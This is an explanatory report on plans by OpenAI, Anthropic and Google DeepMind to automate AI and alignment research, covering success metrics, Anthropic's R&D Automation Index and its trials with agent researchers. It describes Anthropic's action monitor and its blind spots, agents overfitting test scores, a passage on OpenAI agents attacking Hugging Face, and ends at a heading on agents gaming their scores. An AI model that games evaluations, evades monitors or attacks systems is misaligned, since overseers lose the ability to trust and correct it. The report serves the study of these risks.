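The objection is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the definition in September to fit what it had built, since Pachocki had described the intern in much the same way six months earlier. OpenAI also published several figures that make its agents look less impressive. The more serious problem is that it never said in advance how often the intern would have to succeed, so the word "can" covers a system that completes one task in twenty as well as one that completes nineteen.

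The original target also required interns to "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. To judge this, OpenAI relied on measures of activity and on what it called an impression shared by many staff. It cautioned that the overall pace of research would probably rise more slowly than those measures, because a delay at any stage can hold up the rest.

**Agent-workdays.** By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of run time, for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, summed over agents running in parallel, such as four agents running for 6.2 hours each. OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, although Kahn reported the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. An agent can spend hours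 repeating a failed experiment, or take ten minutes to fix a bug that would have taken a person all day. The figure does show how quickly use has grown, because before June the agents' total run time was below the hours worked by people.

The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. These figures don't measure how much the agents helped. The number of experiments per active experimenter, which is closer to a measure of research output, also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had grown significantly too, which would allow more experiments even without agents. A fall in questions to one of its main technical support channels is perhaps better evidence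 that agents were useful. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic, so researchers were probably taking many of these questions to agents.

OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents succeeded by using an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to label the outcomes of their tasks. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. From January to July, the estimated success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

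These rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Suppose it labels 40 of 100 tasks as successes and 20 as failures, and cannot determine the outcome of the other 40. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Fuzzy tasks are the most likely to be excluded, and much alignment research is fuzzy. The classifier can also label a failure as a success, particularly if it misses the same kinds of errors as the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which covers a later OpenAI update, notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

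More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This does not contradict OpenAI's claim, since an intern may need direction. But the figure doesn't measure how much people contributed, because an intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to replacing the whole plan. It also excludes failed tasks.

Four to eight hours is at most one working day, and OpenAI's text gives no success rate for the tasks of "a few days" that its definition includes. OpenAI omitted from its graph of success rates any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so it may have had too few long tasks to report. The September evidence establishes that agents were doing a great deal of well-defined research work at OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence that they could reliably do the longest tasks in the definition.

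### What OpenAI reported in November

OpenAI published an update in November 2026 under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). This time it estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These are large gains in seven months. Still, a month after OpenAI had declared the intern goal met, its agents failed to complete about two thirds of the day-long tasks without help. By METR's 50% threshold, their time horizon would be roughly two to four hours, or slightly less. Human help, which OpenAI's definition allows, would raise it. A year earlier, Pachocki had estimated about five hours for the models available then, but he was judging them by contests, where the problems are self-contained and the answers easy to check,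 so his estimate is not interchangeable with one based on a company's daily research.

Success also varied widely with the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report on the update.

| Type of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
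| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The 29% is probably the most relevant figure here, though also among the lowest, because alignment researchers spend much of their time building ways to test models. All of these rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegated, and that may have changed as the agents improved. The rates would understate the models' progress if researchers started handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

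In the same report, OpenAI researchers working on safety and on post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although AI had helped to carry them out. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These accounts agree with the September data, in which high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Shares of text are a rough guide to planning, since an important decision can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also said directly that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

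OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. Senior researcher Noam Brown told The Information before the September announcement that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In the November update, OpenAI reported a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are better evidence of the agents' value than token bills, because respondents had to weigh the agents against something else they need. However, the trade was hypothetical, and researchers who rely heavily on a tool may still overestimate how much it speeds up the research.

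### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Its plan for 2028 is a general AI researcher meant to advance both alignment and deep learning, the technology behind current AI. OpenAI said in September 2026, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

This is most plausible for engineering, because an agent that can write, run and debug an experiment can do so for either kind of research. It may be less true of the decisions that Leike's team had wanted to automate, such as which alignment experiments are worth running. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published alongside its September measurements, that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. If this continues, OpenAI could have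 a system that is very good at raising benchmark scores well before it has one that can judge whether a safety test is informative.

Even a system that is equally good at both would help alignment only as much as OpenAI used it for that purpose. Neither of the September 2026 posts repeats the 2023 pledge of computing power or reserves any share of the automated researcher's time for alignment, though Pachocki wrote that OpenAI must direct automated research towards new methods and theories of alignment and monitoring. OpenAI says that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. That figure counts the work of people and does not show how much alignment research the agents did.

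Automated research is now OpenAI's highest research priority. Pachocki named three overall aims for the company and said that by far the most urgent was to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem and keep people involved as AI improves itself. He believed OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics by focusing on it, but the company had chosen not to because automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement (RSI) seemed more pressing. RSI occurs when AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, which then speeds up development further.

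Pachocki directed research towards RSI mainly because he thought it was the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. He also argued that alignment had usually advanced together with AI generally. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was essential to the first AI assistants, and researchers could begin monitoring models' chains of thought only once models reasoned in text. On this view, an automated researcher that worked only on alignment would miss some of the advances that alignment depends on.

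Leike argued that OpenAI could accept an alignment tax on an automated researcher it used only in-house. The competitive reason for building one weakens this argument, because a system meant to keep OpenAI ahead of other companies still has to compete, at least indirectly, and any safety measure that slows it down reduces OpenAI's lead.

Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI systems, such as agents that break into computers. Kahn called this reasoning circular, since the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is not strictly circular, because dangerous systems may come from developers that OpenAI does not control. But if every developer reasons this way, each defensive system gives other developers a reason to hurry. Pachocki seems to have recognized this. He wrote that the need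 for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

OpenAI made a similar admission the same day, saying that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" and could not assume that safety work would keep pace with model capabilities. It promised to slow down or stop if it could not make a system safe enough, and it had already paused some training that summer after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In November it added that its reports on research automation did not mean it intended to pursue full RSI.

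OpenAI can meet its March 2028 target without full RSI. A supervised researcher that completes large projects would qualify, even if people still chose the projects and decided what to do with the results. But people would do less of the work with each improvement to the system, and OpenAI has not said at what point the system's work would amount to the kind of self-improvement that the company does not know how to make safe. OpenAI repeated the March 2028 date in the September post and appears to have kept to it through November.

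## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they plan

Anthropic also wants AI systems to do alignment research, but has not announced when it expects to have an automated alignment researcher. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, plans to use AI to help people oversee other AI systems. It appears to have no named goal or date for automating alignment research itself.

### Anthropic's aim

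When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he announced that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three had been part of the Superalignment plan. This time he gave no deadline and pledged no computing power.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, describes a three-stage plan that uses automated research in its second stage. In the first stage, developers prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. This preparation includes keeping up with the most capable AI and building safeguards that would work even if a system tried to cause harm. In the second stage, which Bowman calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI takes on much of the remaining safety work. The third stage is life with transformative AI.

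In this plan, people make early systems safe to use before giving them the harder research. That works only if the safeguards can contain a system capable enough to do the research, and OpenAI had acknowledged in 2022 that even the least capable system useful for this work might be too dangerous. Bowman called the essay his own best guess at what Anthropic, or a similar developer, would need to accomplish, and it is not a company commitment.

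In 2025, Anthropic described on its Alignment Science blog how misaligned models could undermine such a plan. If models have a motive to sabotage research or hold back their best work, researchers at best lose the use of their most powerful tools because they cannot trust them, and at worst trust the models and never notice the sabotage. Anthropic thought researchers were unlikely to learn in time how to tell whether a model that seemed aligned really was.

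In June 2026, Anthropic discussed the automation of AI development as a whole in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It describes a trend that could end with Claude designing and training its own successor. On 4 June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Clark's argument that this could happen "without human involvement". Favaro and Clark stressed that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

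They reported that Claude could find its own way to solve a loosely specified engineering problem, and could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. In one test with a fixed goal, Claude had to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Claude was still much worse than people at deciding which goals to pursue.

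Anthropic tried to measure part of this gap in judgment using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

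Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision could have been better, which favours the model. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that 20% also holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers overall only if more than about two thirds of their decisions were like those in the first set. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they choose research directions as well as people do.

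Anthropic thinks AI will probably come to do most of its development work while people set research directions and judge results. It has already found that human code review slows it down. Anthropic says it is "least certain" about how the alignment problem would be solved if AI systems instead build their successors without people. Well-aligned models with good research judgment might find solutions that people have missed, or might choose to stop. But the rare misalignment in today's models could grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

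Anthropic came closest to describing the role it might give Claude in an August 2026 post about its latest trial of automated alignment research. The company argued that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Anthropic wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors." Claude would then carry out the training meant to make the next model safe, not just suggest methods for people to review. By writing "might," Anthropic left open whether it will do this.

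The same post says that automated alignment post-training could become practical "in the near term". In this kind of post-training, an AI system finds and applies training that reduces known failures, such as deception, in another model. An automated alignment researcher would also have to judge which failures matter and whether the tests for them are good, so automating post-training would not be enough to build one.

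Anthropic's other statements about timing are no more specific. Its timeline of AI development in *When AI builds itself* gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves. The company also says that, if the trend in task length continues, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. This forecast is only about task length, and a system could do weeks of programming without being able to judge an alignment result.

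### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

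- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, decides what work it requires, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of all the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the 26% it leads, so about two thirds of the work was at AL3.

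"Leads" refers to how a task gets done, so Claude can lead a task that a person chose. For example, a researcher could ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, then watch while Claude leads the work. The definition sets no minimum task length, so the task could be one that would take a person an hour or a month.

The rise may look more abrupt than the change in Claude's abilities, because the 26% includes only work that crosses a threshold. Suppose the line between AL3 and AL4 were three interventions per task, and people had to step in five times on each task in February and twice in August. The share of work that Claude leads would jump from zero to 100%, even though people still had to step in on every task.

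Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on internal records such as Slack messages and documents. These models may accept an agent's confident report as accurate, or miss a conversation in which a person supplied the main idea. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for such measurements.

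A rating model that overstated Claude's part equally in both months would distort the 26% figure more than the rise. But the records may have changed too, because as agents do more work, they also write more of the messages and documents that describe it. This could make Claude's part look larger. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. These evaluators could test the index by having people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

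The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it does not show how much alignment research Claude leads. Anthropic's figures on computing power give a slightly better indication. From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research, twice its share of about 6% across all AI research and development.

The data cover one week, and safety is a broader category than alignment. Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and notes that safety research can take a lot of staff time without using much computing power. Neither percentage is comparable with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, because that pledge was not limited to computing power for research.

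Anthropic also disclosed how it monitors these agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month, it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. A person supervises each task that Claude leads, but AI systems do nearly all of this safety monitoring, so people may never see the most important cases if those systems miss the same problems Claude does.

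*Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, a Yeni Şafak article that cites The Washington Post, reports that the index is meant to help the public see how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, but that Anthropic did not say how close the company itself is. If the index reached 100% at AL4, people would still supervise every task. The index does not predict when, or whether, that supervision would become unnecessary.

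### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind's April 2025 position paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treats the arrival of AGI by 2030 as plausible and describes how the company would try to make it safe. Daniel Filan discussed the paper with one of its roughly 30 authors in AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025).

In DeepMind's plan, AI mainly helps people check other AI systems. DeepMind calls this amplified oversight, its name for scalable oversight. DeepMind also expects that AI may have to take on more safety work if automated research makes progress much faster. It says the approach is not mainly meant for building an AI system that does safety research, although developers could adapt it for that.

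In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah, the paper's first author and DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety, explained why he would not prepare much for automated alignment research. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had remarked that he heard much more about automating safety research from OpenAI and Anthropic than from DeepMind. Shah said at the start that he was giving his own opinions, not DeepMind's.

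Shah expects alignment research to progress by researchers looking at what is going wrong with current models, forecasting what might go wrong with the next few, and using fairly ordinary machine-learning research to fix it. He argues that this work closely resembles research on making AI more capable, so an AI system that greatly speeds up capabilities research should also be able to speed up alignment research if the developer gives it enough computing power. He accepts that the two kinds of research differ considerably today, but he expects the differences to shrink as AI systems approach the ability to automate either. Since nobody knows what those systems will look like, he thinks researchers should work on other problems now and adapt later.

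The argument is weaker for fuzzy tasks than for experiments. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that alignment has more of these tasks, AI could speed up capabilities research well before it is equally useful for alignment. Developers who had waited would then have little time to catch up.

DeepMind's work on oversight is still preparation for automated alignment researchers. A developer will need ways to check such a system's work whatever the system is like, and methods that help people find errors should remain useful even if the tools for running research agents change completely.

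Shah's judgment may also be out of date. He gave the interview before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so he could not have considered the index or OpenAI's September claim to have built a research intern.

Shah was more worried about governance than about automating technical research. An AI system that speeds up machine-learning research may lack the skills to help governments, and governments may be unwilling to use it. He said speeding up governance was one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

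He also said that opinion had changed on whether pretraining data should include alignment papers. Two or three years earlier, people had favoured adding them so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. He said the prevailing view was now closer to the opposite, because a model might learn from such papers to play a malicious AI, and a misaligned model could learn in detail about the safeguards it would have to evade.

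Leaving these papers out of the training data hampers automated alignment research, because a researcher needs to know its field. Developers could instead let the system look up papers during a task, but unless they controlled which papers it saw, it could also read about the safeguards. Shah did not say whether DeepMind filters its own training data this way.

Shah would not necessarily delegate every question even to a perfectly aligned AI. His example is anthropic reasoning, a branch of philosophy that asks what observers can infer from the fact that they exist (the name is unrelated to the company Anthropic). On some theories, a person and an AI with the same evidence should reach different conclusions because they are different observers. People might then be wrong to adopt the AI's answer even if it was right for the AI.

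DeepMind usually plans between three months and five years ahead, according to Shah. He does not think anyone can identify every problem that superintelligence will raise, so he would rather prepare for the next several generations of models. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, had hoped to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence in four years.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, have both publicly forecast when AGI will arrive. Neither appears to have named an automated alignment researcher as a company goal or given a date for one. This is only weak evidence about what DeepMind is doing internally. Shah said Google is very cautious about making public commitments, and he corrected Wiblin for asking what the company was "committing to" rather than what it was planning.

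### How the plans compare

The table covers what each developer has said publicly. The entries for DeepMind include Shah's personal views where it has made no fuller statement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI would do | AI research in general, including alignment; alignment alone in the 2023 plan | Alignment research, and a growing share of all AI development | Help people oversee AI; no named automated researcher |
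| Date | Research intern by September 2026, automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None | None |
| Human direction | People set research priorities; the 2028 system would have much more autonomy under supervision | People set goals and supervise; Claude might later align its successors directly | People judge with AI help; no stated plan to hand over alignment research |
| Training | AI-assisted evaluation in the 2023 plan | Unclear whether current methods can produce good research judgment | Shah expects training episodes of at most a week or a month; DeepMind has tested approval of individual steps |

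Shah's view is close to OpenAI's claim that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. Shah and OpenAI both assume that the two roles require much the same skills. But OpenAI has made building such a system its highest research priority, while Shah would wait to see what the systems are like. Anthropic has tested Claude directly on alignment problems, so it relies less on the assumption that general research ability will carry over.

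OpenAI's plan is easier to check because it has dates, although its definitions are loose. Anthropic has set no target to check its progress against. If Anthropic keeps publishing the index, outsiders can at least see whether people are directing less of the work, but the ratings will need independent checks.

Shah argues that an AI system that writes code extremely well is still a tool, like a better microscope, and that research will accelerate sharply only when AI systems supply new ideas across the whole field. The AL4 level does not show whether they do, because Claude could lead a task by testing a researcher's idea or by coming up with a better one, and both would count towards the 26%.

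## Anthropic's trials of automated alignment researchers

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which copies of Claude did alignment research with little human direction. In April, nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In August, teams of agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Both studies came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Jan Leike, who had planned an automated alignment researcher at OpenAI, co-wrote the April study.

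The agents were existing Claude models whose task was to raise a score. Each agent tried a method, read the resulting score and decided what to try next. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm would have used that score to change the agent's weights. The two studies describe training only the models that the agents experimented on, and Anthropic has not reported training the agents themselves on this work.

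### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, took up the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed at OpenAI in 2023. It used two small open-weight Qwen models, one with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The gap to close between them was large, and a training run took less than two hours.

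The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the student performed as well as one trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues held out two other tasks, checking mathematics solutions and code, to test whether the methods worked elsewhere.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 working in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agent had tools for training and running models, and code for methods that people had already tried. The sandbox did not contain the correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the correct labels and returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code so that the others could build on it.

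The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. This made a large difference. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human result, according to Anthropic.

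More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, writing code and running the full experiment. Agents without it did better because they could first run a small test of the assumption behind an idea. A list of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance also worked badly, because many of them sounded sensible but failed in practice.

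### What the score of 0.97 means

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. They ran for a combined 800 hours, and the project cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison was unequal. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents started with code for those methods and could invent new ones. The agents also had far more time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours in total. The result does not show that an agent-hour is worth more than a researcher's hour, but at $22 per agent-hour, a developer can afford a great many of them.

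The 0.97 figure is also probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to work on those particular test examples. A fair final score needs data that wasn't used to choose between methods, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data researchers use to make that choice.

### How one of the methods works

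Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and trains the student on those estimates instead of the labels. For a pair of replies, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. The method uses several wordings and both orders, and averages the answers. This gives $p$, the probability that A is better, without using the teacher's label.
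2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on pairs like this one. Let $t$ be the probability that the teacher picks A when A is better, and $f$ the probability that it picks A when B is better. The estimates depend on features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it. The method needs no correct labels for this step, because it looks for the values that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
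3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule. If the teacher picked A, the probability that A really is better is

$$P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{teacher picks A}) = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

4. Train the strong model on these probabilities.
5. Use the trained model's predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again, recalculate the probabilities and retrain. The method does this twice.

Suppose the teacher picks A, but the strong model gives A only a 30% chance. If the teacher is unreliable on such pairs, with $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.4$, the formula puts the probability of A at 0.21 / 0.49, or 43%, so the new label favours B. If the teacher is reliable, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the probability is 79% and the new label still favours A.

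People can follow this method, and most of its parts are standard statistics. Wen and colleagues say the same of the agents' other methods so far, although they call a few alien. Understanding and checking the methods took the team far less time than inventing them would have.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

The agents' best method generalized to the two held-out tasks. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, with its settings retuned but its design unchanged. The code result was still about double that of the best human-tuned method. Anthropic reports that the agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

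The researchers then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues blame the method's first step, saying the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

If the strong model has no preference, $p$ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to $t/(t+f)$. This is above one half whenever the teacher is better than chance, so the method never reverses the teacher's choices. The student learns those choices, with less weight on the doubtful ones.

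Accounts of this test differ. Anthropic's summary says the company tried the agents' most effective method on Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The technical post says the method was EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. The method that reached 0.97 therefore seems not to have had a production test. One failure, with one method and one simple way of asking for the model's preferences, is little evidence of how often such methods would transfer. The study included no other production test, so there is also no evidence that any of them would.

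### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, agents had to repair models rather than improve a general training technique. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) went further by comparing the agents' methods with ideas from experienced researchers and testing agents on an early version of a Claude model.

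For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each researcher agent then repeated the same loop:

1. Read the survey, the shared forum and a leaderboard of earlier methods, and choose an idea.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude. The monitor rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
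4. Train the target model, a small open-weight model, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score.

Anthropic calls the score the "safety gap closed". On a single benchmark, it is the method's improvement over the untrained model's score, divided by the improvement needed for a perfect score. If a method raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, it closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores).

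This mean penalizes uneven results, and a method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. The best sycophancy method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but only 26% overall, which implies about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been 36%.

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
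| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
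| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also withheld a benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

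A third check used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. A judge model scores the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods helped with almost every failure, but not always as much as they had on the benchmarks. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. That is little more than a quarter of the way to 1, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

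A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well on Petri as the winner, so later methods may have improved only the benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues leave this open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

The methods also seem to have made models worse at following instructions. The full report's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the capability check, which catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no effect and the ten cases were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic's summary says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized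 Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautiously worded version of the report, says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The study team then implemented and scored the ideas.

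The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score for each. The highest of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took longer to beat the best human idea, 8.6 hours on average. For jailbreaks, five agents sharing their results took 14.5 hours to beat an idea its author had never been able to test. The agents' advantage seems to come largely from how many ideas they can test.

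Anthropic's chart for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. It compares the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average human proposal. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. It compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all the agents read a survey of methods that human researchers had published, and mostly refined those methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

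*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reported a similar result in a different field. Claude Opus 4.6 raised scores on 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks by 10.4% on average, largely through standard changes such as longer training and larger models. The paper calls this "auto-engineering, not auto-research".

Agents can be pushed towards less obvious ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as surprising, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas, and their benchmark scores did not fall. On Petri, the novel method scored much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

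### Sonnet 5 and an early Opus 4.8

Anthropic says it might one day have Claude align its own successors, and the last experiment in the August study came closest to that job. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved after some initial alignment training but before most of it. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but could not change the training method, and its score came from Petri.

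In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, had closed 72%.

This comparison is biased towards Sonnet 5, which chose its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final figure. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems outside the ten. The full report omits this claim and says only that other developers' published procedures used 100 to 1,000 times more data.

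The experiment was also a limited test of whether a weak model can align a strong one, because the two models are close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on it. The experiment does show that an agent guided by an automatic audit can make rapid progress on a large commercial model.

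### How the agents gamed their scores

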